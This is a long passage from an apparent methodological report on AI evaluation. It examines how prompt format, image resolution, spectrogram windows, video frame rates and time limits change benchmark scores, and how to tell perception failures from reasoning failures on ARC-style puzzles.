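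The score of a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary, but two small reasoning models in the same study scored far below the maximum. One of them, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, scored 56.7%, 57.9% and 56.6% with the three prompts. When the options were shuffled, 150 of its correct answers became wrong and 158 wrong answers became correct. Ku attributes most of these changes to chance, since the model often changed its answer even when the question stayed the same.

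Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found larger effects from some changes. They altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in several ways and recorded the largest drop of each kind:

| Model | Extra characters around the prompt | Typos, split words and similar changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 points | 6.5 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.8 points | 9.3 points |
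| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 points | 9.4 points |

The two commercial models handled extra spaces, quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt much better than the Llama models did, but had no clear advantage with damaged words. More reasoning may not fix the problem with damaged words, since *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's thinking mode lost an average of 14.7 points to keyboard typos, more than its standard mode did. That comparison used only 100 questions per task, and a typo, unlike a new separator, damages the text.

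The symbols in a puzzle also still matter. In Beger and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 did worse when ARC grids did not use their usual digits. So layout now has little effect on how strong reasoning models score on familiar exam questions, but there is less reason to assume this for grids or networks. None of these 2026 studies repeated FormatSpread's search, or the comparison of nine ways to write a network, on the year's leading models.

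Rankings still change with the format, especially when models are close. In Ku's study, GPT-5 came first with all three prompts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were at most 0.7 points apart, swapped places behind it. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models and found that a single kind of change altered the order in 63% of cases. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, a 2025 study of questions about pictures, found similar shifts among seven models, although the top model stayed the same on some datasets.

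In Parupudi's experiment, four of the 12 models came first in at least one of the 26 configurations. Only two configurations used likelihood scoring, so the winner must also have changed among the 24 that scored written answers. Two of the four winners came first in only one configuration each, one by a single question and the other by three. The other two winners took the rest of the 26 configurations between them, with median leads of about 180 and 100 questions.

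## Setting resolution, sampling rate and time limits

Besides choosing the encoding, a tester has to set the time limits and the resolution of any pictures, recordings or videos. The tester can roughly estimate sensible settings with arithmetic, but still has to vary them and see where the score stops improving.

### Pixels per cell

ARC-AGI-3 uses a board of 64 by 64 cells. If the board is drawn 512 pixels wide, each cell is 8 pixels wide. If a model reads images in patches 16 pixels wide, each patch covers four cells, and to locate a red cell the model has to work out which of the four is red. Claude's 28-pixel patches would cover about 12 cells each.

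To give every cell its own patch, the tester would draw the board 64 × 28 = 1,792 pixels wide for Claude, or 64 × 32 = 2,048 pixels wide for a model with 32-pixel patches. Either picture has 4,096 patches, so the next question is whether the service will accept it at full size. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, give the limits:

- Claude 4.7 and later models take up to 4,784 patches, so the 1,792-pixel board arrives intact.
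- Earlier Claude models took only 1,568 patches. They would shrink the board to about 1,092 pixels, or 17 pixels per cell, and the cells would no longer line up with the patches.
- GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol keep an image at full size by default, but reject it if it needs more than 30,000 patches. At the setting called "high", they shrink it to at most 2,500 patches, which leaves 25 pixels per cell. "High" therefore gives a large picture less detail than the default.

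One patch per cell is a safe starting point, but models can read details much smaller than a patch. Vohra and Xu gave seven models an eye exam, with random five-character codes printed on plain grey images of four sizes. This is how tall a capital letter had to be, in pixels of the original image, for a model to read half the codes:

| Model and setting | 1,024 wide | 2,048 wide | 4,096 wide | 8,000 wide |
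|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |

The letters have to be larger on the larger images mainly because the service shrinks those images first. Vohra and Xu checked this by also shrinking images to the limit for earlier Claude models, which reduces the pixels per side by a further factor of 1.74. On the largest image, the letters had to be 1.73 times as tall for Haiku and 1.78 times as tall for Sonnet. On the next largest, the ratio was only about 1.55, so shrinking does not fully explain why the letters have to be larger.

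Checking that letters are readable is also a low standard for real photos. Vohra and Xu asked models 601 questions about small objects in large photos. Sending each photo with up to nine enlarged sections, or tiles, raised the scores of the Claude and Gemini models by 11 to 14.5 points. Tiles helped even when Claude had received the photo at full size, adding 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu think tiles help because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photo.

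GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 50.7% on the whole photos, largely because the service rejected 215 of them and each rejection counted as a wrong answer. The model scored 79.0% on the rest. Testers should therefore log error messages separately from answers.

The Claude models warned fairly reliably when a picture was too coarse, but the Gemini models did not. When the tiles led to the right answer and the whole photo did not, models from both companies said they could not tell from the whole photo in about half the cases. In the rest, they gave a wrong answer. The Claude models mostly reported low confidence in these answers, so 91 to 95% of all their cases came with some warning. The Gemini models always reported high confidence, which left only 52 to 57% of their cases with a warning.

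The resolution a test needs depends on its questions. *Native Visual Understanding* (2025) separates benchmarks that depend on fine detail, such as reading documents and charts, from those that depend on the general content of a scene, which are less sensitive to resolution. Even for reading, extra pixels eventually stop helping. *ReadBench* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash read pages of text about equally well at 72 and 300 pixels per inch. On one of the two tests in *VisTW* (2025), which uses images from Taiwan, scores levelled off at about half the original resolution.

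Models can also lose accuracy when images are too small. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), one model's accuracy fell to 8.68% when the images shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. Accuracy declined more gradually for Llama 3.2 11B Vision, which resizes every image to a fixed resolution.

A score that stays flat as the resolution rises does not prove that the model sees the picture well. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models counted things in pictures that contradicted what they had learned. Their average accuracy rose only from 15.4% at 384 pixels to 18.3% at 1,152, apparently because they answered from memory.

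### Windows in a spectrogram

A spectrogram is made from short slices of sound called *windows*. Two simultaneous tones appear as separate streaks if their frequencies differ by at least about 1/*T* hertz, where *T* is the length of the window in seconds. A 25-millisecond window can therefore separate tones about 40 Hz apart, and a 100-millisecond window can separate tones about 10 Hz apart.

Middle C is about 262 Hz and the C♯ above it is about 277 Hz, a gap of roughly 16 Hz. The choice of window decides whether a test taker can see both notes:

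| Window | Measurements at compact disc rate | C and C♯ played together | Two clicks 50 ms apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ms | about 1,100 | one blurred streak | two marks |
| 100 ms | 4,410 | two streaks, just separate | one blurred mark |

The longer window separates the notes but blurs the timing. Overlapping the windows gives the picture more columns, but each column still averages over the full window. Most programs also fade the sound in and out within each window, which makes the frequencies somewhat harder to separate, so 100 milliseconds is borderline here. The problem is smaller for higher notes, because the gap between neighbouring notes doubles with each octave. It also matters less for single notes, since a program can find the centre of one blurred streak fairly accurately.

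Dowe and Hernández-Orallo use dolphin calls as an example of a sound with information at several resolutions. Whistles appear as horizontal streaks in their spectrogram, and echolocation clicks appear as large wedges. A long window suits the whistles and a short one suits the clicks, so a tester who needs both can supply two spectrograms.

The sampling rate sets a separate limit, because a recording can only capture frequencies up to half the number of measurements per second. A compact disc reaches about 22,000 Hz. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, first converts every recording to 16,000 measurements a second, which removes everything above 8,000 Hz. That is enough for transcribing speech, but recordings converted this way would be a poor test of whether a model can tell two cymbals apart.

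### Frames per second

Most models that watch video receive a series of still frames. If an event lasts a fifth of a second and the model gets one frame per second, there is a 20% chance that a frame will show the event. At five frames per second, at least one frame will always show it. Seeing which way something moved takes at least two frames, so the tester would need ten frames per second to guarantee two frames of the event.

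Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Video*, built a test around such events, for example a ball changing direction. In a sample of 300 videos, 88% of the events that decided the answer lasted a second or less. They gave four models the same 1,000 questions at different frame rates, with these scores in per cent:

| Model | 1 per second | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 36.6 |
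| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.6 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 25.7 |

Both Gemini models gain about ten points between one and five frames per second but show no clear gain after that. People scored 84.3% on a sample of the questions, so a low frame rate accounts for only a small part of the gap between the models and people. Human reviewers found that at eight frames per second, the frames contained enough evidence to answer more than 90% of a sample of 300 questions. The open-weight models answered only 21 to 32% of those questions correctly.

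The frame rate could easily have distorted the main ranking. Seed-2.0-Pro came first with 39.6%, using its provider's own video processing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% at one frame per second. At five frames per second, the gap shrinks from 12.7 points to 1.3. The three Seed models also changed order when Liu and colleagues gave them all one frame per second and at most 64 frames.

Limits on the number of frames can make the stated sampling rate misleading. In the comparison above, models that take video as separate frames received at most 128 frames at the higher rates. That covers eight seconds at 16 frames per second, so a one-minute video at that setting would have been sampled about twice a second.

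More frames can also lower scores. In *LazySloth* (2026), Qwen 2.5 VL 7B scored 47.0% on one set of clips at one frame per second and 11.5% when it received every frame. The clips were a few seconds long and fitted easily into the model's input, so lack of space did not cause the drop. Gemma 4 E4B scored about the same at every rate. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that some older open models scored highest at five frames per second and did worse at 15 to 25.

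The best sampling rate also depends on what the tester scores. *Animation2Code* (2026) asks models to write code that reproduces an animation. As Gemini received more frames, its match to the original's appearance levelled off at about four frames per second, but its match to the motion kept improving up to 16.

If a model marks the answers, the rate at which it samples video frames can also affect the score. *LabInstruct* (2026) tests programs that generate videos of laboratory procedures. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the marker, the average score for the same videos rose from 22.6 at two frames per second to 35.2 at eight. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the average stayed between 34.5 and 36.3. The same three generators led throughout.

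Many video tests hardly depend on timing. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, examined 115 of them. On the 51 where they shuffled the frames, models kept a median of 96% of the score they got with ordered frames. They also tried sharper frames and more frequent frames with one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Scores rose clearly more with sharper frames on eleven benchmarks and with more frequent frames on three. On the rest, the two gains were within five points of each other. For long videos, the total number of frames mattered more. Of 30 benchmarks with videos averaging at least five minutes, scores rose by five points or more on 18 when more frames were used, and were still rising on nine at 600 frames.

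At the other extreme, the videos in *Time Blindness* (2025) show images and words that are visible only in motion, because each single frame looks like random noise. Three people tried 120 of these videos:

| Frames per second | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 12.8% | 59.4% | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| Four models from 2024 and 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The full table shows that people need about 20 frames per second to do well on this test, and that a low frame rate did not cause the models' poor scores. Testing only at one frame per second would make people and models look equally bad.

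### Exposure time and working time

A test can show a problem briefly but allow plenty of time to respond, so exposure time and working time need separate settings. A well-known example is an experiment with Ayumu, a young chimpanzee.

In an experiment Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published in 2007, five numerals appeared briefly on a touch screen and then turned into white squares. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had replaced. Matsuzawa's account, reposted as *Cognitive Tradeoff Theory* (2021), gives exposure times of 650, 430 and 210 milliseconds. Ayumu, a chimpanzee, was right about 80% of the time at all three. People did worse as the exposure got shorter, and at 210 milliseconds none of the nine human participants came close to his score.

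Inoue and Matsuzawa took this as evidence that young chimpanzees have a better memory of this kind than human adults. However, Ayumu had practised the task over many sessions, while the people had no practice. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Collins's *Humans 1, Chimps 0* reviews this and later criticism and concludes that the claim of superior working memory does not hold up.

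Practice may not fully explain Ayumu's advantage over people. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the task online, and about 170 people played it. The 66 best players came within 5% of Ayumu's accuracy on five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds or less, but their version was easier because the numerals were always consecutive, starting from 1. With nine numerals at 210 milliseconds, only 75 of 2,347 human attempts succeeded, and the best player got 18% right. Ayumu reportedly managed eight numerals about 80% of the time. Even with nine numerals, people usually touched the first one correctly, so they could see the numerals but lost track of their positions.

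People also got about 10% fewer items right when Roberts and Quillinan replaced the numerals with colours, arrows or arbitrary symbols. Matsuzawa, however, had suggested that people find the task hard because the meanings they attach to numerals put an extra load on working memory.

A single exposure time would have given a very incomplete picture of this ability, which is narrow in any case. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews a range of experiments and estimates that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, compared with about seven for human adults.

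A limit on working time would have favoured Ayumu in a different way. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* compared how quickly chimpanzees and people responded when they had to touch four numerals in order. Ayumu took about 700 milliseconds whether the numerals had one digit or two. People took about 1,000 milliseconds with one digit and 1,500 with two. With a one-second limit, most people would have failed on two-digit numerals even if they knew the order.

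For a language model, exposure lasts as long as the problem remains in its input. A printed question normally stays there until the model answers, but in a long game, exposure to an early board ends when the harness drops the message containing it. A test can limit working time in seconds or by how much the model may write while reasoning. These limits differ because the same amount of reasoning takes longer on a slow or busy computer.

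Finer input can also use up working time. *DriveStreamBench* (2026) has models watch driving videos and decide every second whether to alert the user. Raising the input from one frame per second to two changed the main scores by at most 3.7 points but made each decision take 1.76 to 1.97 times as long.

### The anytime test

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes an *anytime test*, which adjusts its own difficulty and working time. It is designed to test anything from a slow animal to a fast program, without the tester knowing the subject's speed beforehand, and to give a usable score whenever it is stopped.

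The test taker acts in a series of small environments and receives rewards between −1 and 1. Someone who acts at random averages zero. The first environment has the lowest possible complexity and lasts one microsecond. After each environment, the test makes two changes:

```
new complexity = old complexity × (1 + average reward / 2)
new time       = old time × 1.5
```

At complexity 8, an average reward of 0.5 moves the test taker up to 10, and an average of −0.5 moves it down to 6. The final score is the average reward over all the environments.

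The change in complexity is proportional to the reward, to stop a test taker from failing slightly on purpose to return to easy environments and collect high rewards there. Under this rule, a big step down in complexity requires a big loss, which counts in the final score. A test taker could also act quickly at random until its average happens to be positive, and then stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe counter this by ignoring more of the recent actions the longer the test taker stays idle. If it makes 100 moves in the first half of the time and then stops, only the first 50 count.

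A fast start adds very little time to the test. The time per environment passes one second after 35 increases, and the environments up to that point take about three seconds in total. A test that started with an hour per environment and then sped up would waste hours on a fast program.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later described the test as slowing down when the results are poor. But in the published procedure, only the complexity depends on the score, and the time increases by half every round regardless.

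A slow test taker therefore loses marks. Suppose a person needs about a second to act, scores zero in the first 35 environments, and averages 0.6 in the next 15. The final score after 50 environments, or about 21 minutes, is 0.18. A program fast enough to average 0.6 from the start would score 0.6. The test also never repeats an environment, so some of the easiest ones are gone by the time the person can act. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that speed affects the score, and note that it matters less the longer the test runs. They offer a version that counts moves instead of seconds, which removes the penalty.

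The test adapts only one part of the interface, the working time. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that it does not adapt the exposure time or consider other kinds of resolution. If a picture is too coarse for the test taker to read, the test will present simpler environments for longer, but the pictures will be just as coarse. Their later search over configurations was meant to fill this gap.

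### Reaction limits in games

Researchers who built game-playing programs had to choose these settings years before language models took such tests. The Atari console shows 60 frames per second. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it until the next choice, so it made 15 decisions a second. This *frame skip* saves computing time but changes the game for the program playing it.

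Braylan and colleagues found in 2015 that the frame skip strongly affected how well a program learned to play each of the six games they tried. In two of the games, a large skip gave the best results published at the time. A program with a large skip acts less often, which can help because each action then has a more visible effect.

The timing can also be too predictable. An Atari game with no randomness responds the same way to the same series of button presses, so a program could score well by memorising a series without using the screen image. In 2018, Machado and colleagues recommended *sticky actions*, where the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action at each frame instead of carrying out the new one. This delays a new action by a third of a frame on average, or about six milliseconds. A person would hardly notice the delay, but a memorised series of thousands of presses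 would no longer work.

When programs began to play professionals, people began to argue about whether the matches were fair. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a team game that demands fast reactions. In 2018, OpenAI increased the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, which is closer to human speed, and reported no noticeable change in how it played. The program beat the world champions the following year. It still received the state of the game as lists of numbers, while its opponents had to read the same information from a screen.

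DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game whose map is much larger than the screen, so people have to move a camera to see different parts of it. The first version could see everything visible to its side at once, and it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move the camera, and in January 2019 MaNa beat it in a live game.

This one game is weak evidence that AlphaStar won the earlier matches because it could see the whole map. The new version had trained for only seven days, and MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar. In DeepMind's internal matches, the camera version was nearly as strong as a version that saw the whole map. A later version with a camera and stricter limits on its actions ranked above 99.8% of active players. The camera was probably a modest handicap that more training could largely overcome.

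### When speed is part of the ability

Whether a test needs a strict time limit depends on whether a correct answer is still useful when it comes late. An alert about a pedestrian is useless after the car has passed, so a driving test should give even a slow system only as much time as it would have on the road. The same applies to real-time games and live interpreting.

For most reasoning problems, differences in speed interfere with measuring ability. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give the example of sorting a series of numbers. If the tester wants to know whether someone can sort them, a time limit that cuts off slow but correct answers makes the score depend on speed as well. Timed and untimed tests for people reflect the same distinction between speed and ability.

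Hernández-Orallo and Dowe caution that if time does not count, a program that tries every possible answer could appear intelligent. A tester can guard against this by setting a generous time limit or by reporting accuracy and time separately. Testers need to choose exposure time separately, since a short exposure makes sense in a test of memory for brief displays but not in a test of sorting.

### Sweeping each setting

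Unless the task fixes a setting, a tester can choose it as follows:

1. Do the arithmetic first. Work out the pixels per cell, the frequency gap that matters or the length of the shortest event, and start from a value that should be just sufficient.
2. Try values on both sides of it, doubling each time, on the same sample of problems. For the 64-by-64 board, that might mean 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels per cell.
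3. Check what arrived. Compare the number of image tokens with the expected number, count the frames, and look for rejected files.
4. Find the *plateau*, the range where further increases no longer raise the score by more than chance would. With 400 problems and a score near 50%, a single score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a gain of one point means little.
5. Choose a value near the start of the plateau, and test at least one higher value in case the score falls again.
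6. Repeat the last few steps with the other settings, then raise them all together once. Sharper frames and more frequent frames compete for the same space in a model's input, so the best value of one may depend on the other.

*WorldReasonBench* (2026), a test of video generators, reports average accuracy of 34.9% at two frames per second, 37.2% at four and 37.6% at eight. Going from four to eight added only 0.4 points but used about a third more visual tokens, so four is a sensible choice.

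Each test taker needs its own sweep because their plateaus can differ. If one setting must be used for everyone, it should lie on as many plateaus as possible, and the tester should report which test takers' plateaus it misses. In the Moment-Video results, five frames per second would suit both Gemini models, while one per second would lower their scores much more than it would lower Qwen3.5-27B's.

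A test report should include the whole curve of scores across settings, not just the score at the chosen setting. If the curve is still rising at the highest setting, the score is probably too low. If the curve is flat, the setting is not what limits the score within the range tested, but the test taker can still fail nearly every problem, as happened with the noise videos and the counting pictures.

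## Telling a failure to perceive from a failure to reason

A model that fails a puzzle even though the picture is sharp enough may have misread the picture, or it may have read the picture correctly but worked out the wrong rule. The score is the same in both cases, but only the second is evidence of weak reasoning.

Wang and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these causes. They suspected that models do badly on ARC-style puzzles mainly because they misread the pictures, and they tested this on three sets of problems:

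- Mini-ARC has smaller grids and fewer colours than ARC.
- ACRE shows six scenes, each with some objects and a board that may or may not light up. The model has to work out which objects set off the board and predict what it will do in new scenes. "Undetermined" is also a possible answer.
- Bongard-LOGO shows one group of drawings that share a concept and another group that lack it. The model decides which group a new drawing belongs to.

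### Describing first, reasoning afterwards

In the ordinary test, the model gets all of a puzzle's pictures at once. Wang and colleagues compared this with a two-stage version:

1. Show a model each picture on its own and ask it to describe the objects, colours and shapes.
2. Give a model the whole puzzle, with the descriptions added to the pictures, and ask for the answer.

Describing each picture separately keeps the rule out of the descriptions. In the puzzle with the falling red bar, a model given both grids might write "a red bar that has dropped to the floor", which states the rule. Given only the first grid, it can only describe a red bar three cells tall that touches the top edge.

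When the same model did both stages, scores rose by 11 to 13 points. GPT-4o went from 8.05% to 20.13% on Mini-ARC (12 to 30 of the 149 puzzles) and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO. LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker open model, went from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o describe the ACRE pictures for LLaVA. These are the scores in per cent:

| Model that answers | Pictures only | With LLaVA's descriptions | With GPT-4o's descriptions |
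|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 22 | 34.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4o scored 71 points higher than LLaVA when both were given only pictures. With GPT-4o's descriptions of the pictures, LLaVA closed 60.5 points of that gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two models differed mainly in perception.

That is a reasonable conclusion for ACRE, but filling in the rest of the table would strengthen it. If GPT-4o did badly with LLaVA's descriptions, that would show that poor descriptions are enough to give a good reasoner a low score. The tester would have to remove the pictures, because GPT-4o could otherwise use them instead of the descriptions.

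Besides perceiving images poorly, LLaVA-1.5 had not been trained to handle several at once, and an ACRE problem has at least seven. Turning the images into text avoids this limit, which may explain part of the 12.5 points LLaVA gained from its own descriptions, but it does not explain the further 48 points it gained from GPT-4o's.

### Finding the earliest failed step

To see where the models went wrong, Wang and colleagues read their written reasoning on 50 problems each from Mini-ARC and ACRE and 100 from Bongard-LOGO. They divided the work into four steps. In the falling-bar puzzle, a model could fail at each step like this:

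| Step | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Perceive the examples | It takes the red bar to be two cells tall. |
| Find the rule | It reads the grids correctly but decides that red bars always move down two rows. |
| Perceive the new grid | It finds the right rule but puts the new bar in the wrong column. |
| Apply the rule | It stops the bar one row above the floor. |

A mistake at one step usually causes mistakes at later steps, so they counted each failure under the earliest step that went wrong:

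| Problems and condition | Misread examples | Wrong rule | Misread new picture | Misapplied rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, pictures only | 38 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mini-ARC, own descriptions | 22 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, pictures only | 25 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 62 |
| Bongard-LOGO, own descriptions | 10 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 73 |
| ACRE, pictures only | 29 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| ACRE, own descriptions | 22 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
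| ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 41 |

When the tasks were given only as pictures, 103 of the 120 failures began with a misread picture. But counting only the earliest mistake makes perception look more important than it is, because a model that misreads the examples might also have failed to find the rule if it had read them perfectly.

The Mini-ARC results suggest that this happened often. Descriptions reduced the number of misread puzzles from 39 to 24, but GPT-4o solved only seven more, and its reasoning failures rose from 5 to 13. With descriptions, it read 26 puzzles correctly and solved 13 of them. If the puzzles it misread were no harder to reason about, perfect perception would have raised its score to about 50%. So eliminating misreading would have prevented only about 19 of the original 44 failures, although misreading was the first error in 39 of them.

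Even that may be optimistic. GPT-4 solved only 35 of the 149 Mini-ARC puzzles when Xu and colleagues gave it the grids as digits, with no pictures to misread. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 is a different model and rows of digits obscure how cells line up vertically.

Lucky guesses also affect the count, because Bongard-LOGO has only two possible answers and a model that guesses is right about half the time. If GPT-4o guessed whenever it missed the concept, it recognised the concept in about 24% of the problems when it scored 62%, and in about 46% when it scored 73%. The descriptions may therefore have raised its recognition rate by about 22 points, twice the 11-point gain in score.

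The samples are small and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so these proportions are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful, but a tester who asks for a grid as the answer should add a step for writing it out. On ConceptARC's pictures, o3 stated the intended rule more often than it produced a correct grid.

### Whether a description does part of the reasoning

A model's own descriptions can help for reasons other than better perception. Wang and colleagues argue instead that any gain must come from perception, because the separate descriptions contain no clues from comparing pictures.

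Describing each picture separately makes the model write more before it answers, which could itself raise the score. Writing too little caused much of Qwen3-VL-8B's trouble with images of mathematics problems. A tester can check for this effect by asking the model to write equally long notes about the whole puzzle instead.

The instructions also told the describing model to look for objects, and choosing the objects can be part of the puzzle. These descriptions are fairer than the lists ARGA made for GPT-4, because ARGA chose its grouping by searching for the solution. But they can still reveal much of the answer. If a Bongard-LOGO concept is "symmetrical" and the description happens to include symmetry, it leaves little to reason out. This is less of a problem for ACRE, because the model must still work out the cause from a list of objects and the state of the board.

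A stricter design limits what the describer can report. In *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025), a vision model answers only short, objective questions about the picture, while a text-only model chooses the questions and draws the conclusion. A tester can read the questions to check whether the text-only model asked the vision model to do any of the reasoning. The design raised accuracy on a test of misleading visual cues by 16.29 points for one vision model, but the system was also trained on 641 questions, so the gain does not measure perception alone.

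For grid puzzles, the simplest check is to have a program supply the exact colour of every cell. This gives the model an accurate description of the grid without hinting at the rule. If the model still fails, misread cells are not the only problem, but it may have trouble following the layout of the text rather than finding the rule.

### ARC Prize's argument from a handcrafted harness

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 intended reasoning to be the main challenge, which is partly why the games wait for the player. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that neither perception of the boards nor the text format was limiting the best models, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it. If the model had been unable to get what it needed from the boards in that format, no strategy could have produced that score.

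This shows that the format did not make the game impossible. It is weaker evidence that the model itself could read the boards, because the Duke harness let it run Python code on its past observations. A short program can find every red cell in a text grid without error, so the 97.1% may partly reflect Opus 4.6's ability to write code that reads the boards. On the game where the harness did not help, the model could have failed either to perceive the board or to reason about it.

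Memory and tools may have mattered more than "the right handcrafted strategy", which ARC Prize credits. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a later harness from the same Duke team. Its prompt is only about 30 lines long. The harness gives the model each board as text, with one character per cell, and keeps a complete log that the model can search with code. Across several leading models, it averaged 18 points higher on the public games than a similar coding agent without the log. Both agents had code tools and text grids, so clearer boards cannot explain the gain. The gain was most evident in games where the current board does not reveal how the game works.

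ARC Prize has other evidence for its view, from 160 replays and reasoning records of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Its staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. In the most common pattern, a model identified what an action did but did not work out the wider rule. In one game, Opus had identified by step 4 that one action rotated a container, and by step 6 that another poured paint. It never combined the two by turning the container and then pouring, which was how to copy the target picture. If we apply Wang and colleagues' method, the earliest failed step here is finding the rule.

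A model may also find a rule and then forget it. Less forgetting probably explains much of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain when OpenAI improved the harness's memory, since the boards stayed the same. For long games, a tester needs to count memory failures separately from perception and reasoning failures.

### Banwait's argument for perception

Banwait argues that perception, not planning, is the main limit on ARC-AGI-3. In his maze comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed after 200 to 300 actions when given the maze as integers, but needed only 12 to 24 when given an image. It needed 12 actions with an added description of the board's structure, and 6 when it could also write code. People need about 10. Each version had only one trial, so the results show that integers can cause serious trouble, but not how often.

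Banwait also tried a harder level of the same game. With screenshots alone, the model ran out of actions. When it also received a briefing that explained the objects and the rules, it finished in 6 actions. He concludes that the model could plan all along but had failed to perceive the board. But the briefing contained the rules that a player is supposed to discover, so a model that saw the board perfectly and could not work out the rules would have improved just as much.

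His largest comparison covers nine ways to present the opening boards of two games. An answer earns up to two points for each of seven things in each game, including which object the player controls, the goal, the gauges and a winning plan, and loses a point for a misleading account.

| Presentation | What it contains | Score out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy Encoder | Text grid with a list of colours and regions | 3 |
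| Exploded Inventory | Each distinct object, enlarged | 3 |
| Surprise Map | Unusual parts of the board highlighted | 4 |
| Look-alike Threads | Lines joining objects of matching shape | 6 |
| Blueprint | Board redrawn with clear floors and walls | 8 |
| Foresight Strip | Predicted results of the possible actions | 12 |
| Visual Routines | Computed distances, enclosures and connections | 15 |
| Role Ledger | Guessed role of each object, with a way to test it | 20 |
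| Fused Briefing | Redrawn board, computed relations and guessed roles | 25 |

The winning presentation labels objects with guesses such as "YOU (80%)" and "GOAL (75%)". It does well, as expected, because answers are scored on identifying the player and the goal. Blueprint, which mostly draws the board more clearly, scored 8, so most of the rise from 3 to 25 came from adding interpretation rather than from making the board easier to see.

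Banwait wrote the answer key in advance, but the grading was not blind. He had also used the same two games to develop the presentations. On 23 other games, his program recovered every grid exactly but identified the player correctly in only 6 of 14 keyboard games. It found the gauge for remaining moves in 10 of 20.

Banwait also ran his whole system on the 25 public games with and without the briefing. It cleared 143 of 183 levels and scored 59.4% without the briefing, and cleared 138 levels and scored 63.5% with it. The runs also differed in other settings, and Banwait does not treat the difference as a measured effect of perception. The small gap gives his theory little support, but it is not strong evidence against it either, since the model already had both a picture and a text grid even without the briefing.

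Banwait's disagreement with ARC Prize is partly about terminology. Banwait attributes 72% of the points lost in the run without the briefing to "perceptual misinduction", defined as a wrong belief about what an object is or does. In one of ARC Prize's replays, Opus 4.7 saw its character and the targets but wrongly believed that a click teleported the character. This is a perceptual failure by Banwait's definition, but ARC Prize counts it as a faulty theory of the game. ARC Prize's description seems better because no single picture shows what a click will do.

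### Newer models and text grids

GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score from text grids once the harness preserved its reasoning. The Strands Agents project, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with text grids and code tools but no screenshots, compared with 30.16% without the Strands harness.

These results are good evidence that text grids do not set a general limit on benchmark scores. They do not show that earlier models could read the grids, or that Opus 5 can do so without code. A stronger model may have better perception, better reasoning or better ways to check its own reading, and the final score does not show which of these improved.

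Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, provide a more useful comparison because they varied both the encoding and the harness. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the 25 public games and added one feature at a time:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness with text grids | 13.33 |
| Pictures instead of text grids | 47.32 |
| More actions and time | 51.66 |
| Continuous conversation, with summaries when it gets too long | 65.82 |
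| Two files for the model's notes | 70.05 |
| Every past picture stored for the model to reopen and enlarge | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values for selected pixels | 99.00 |

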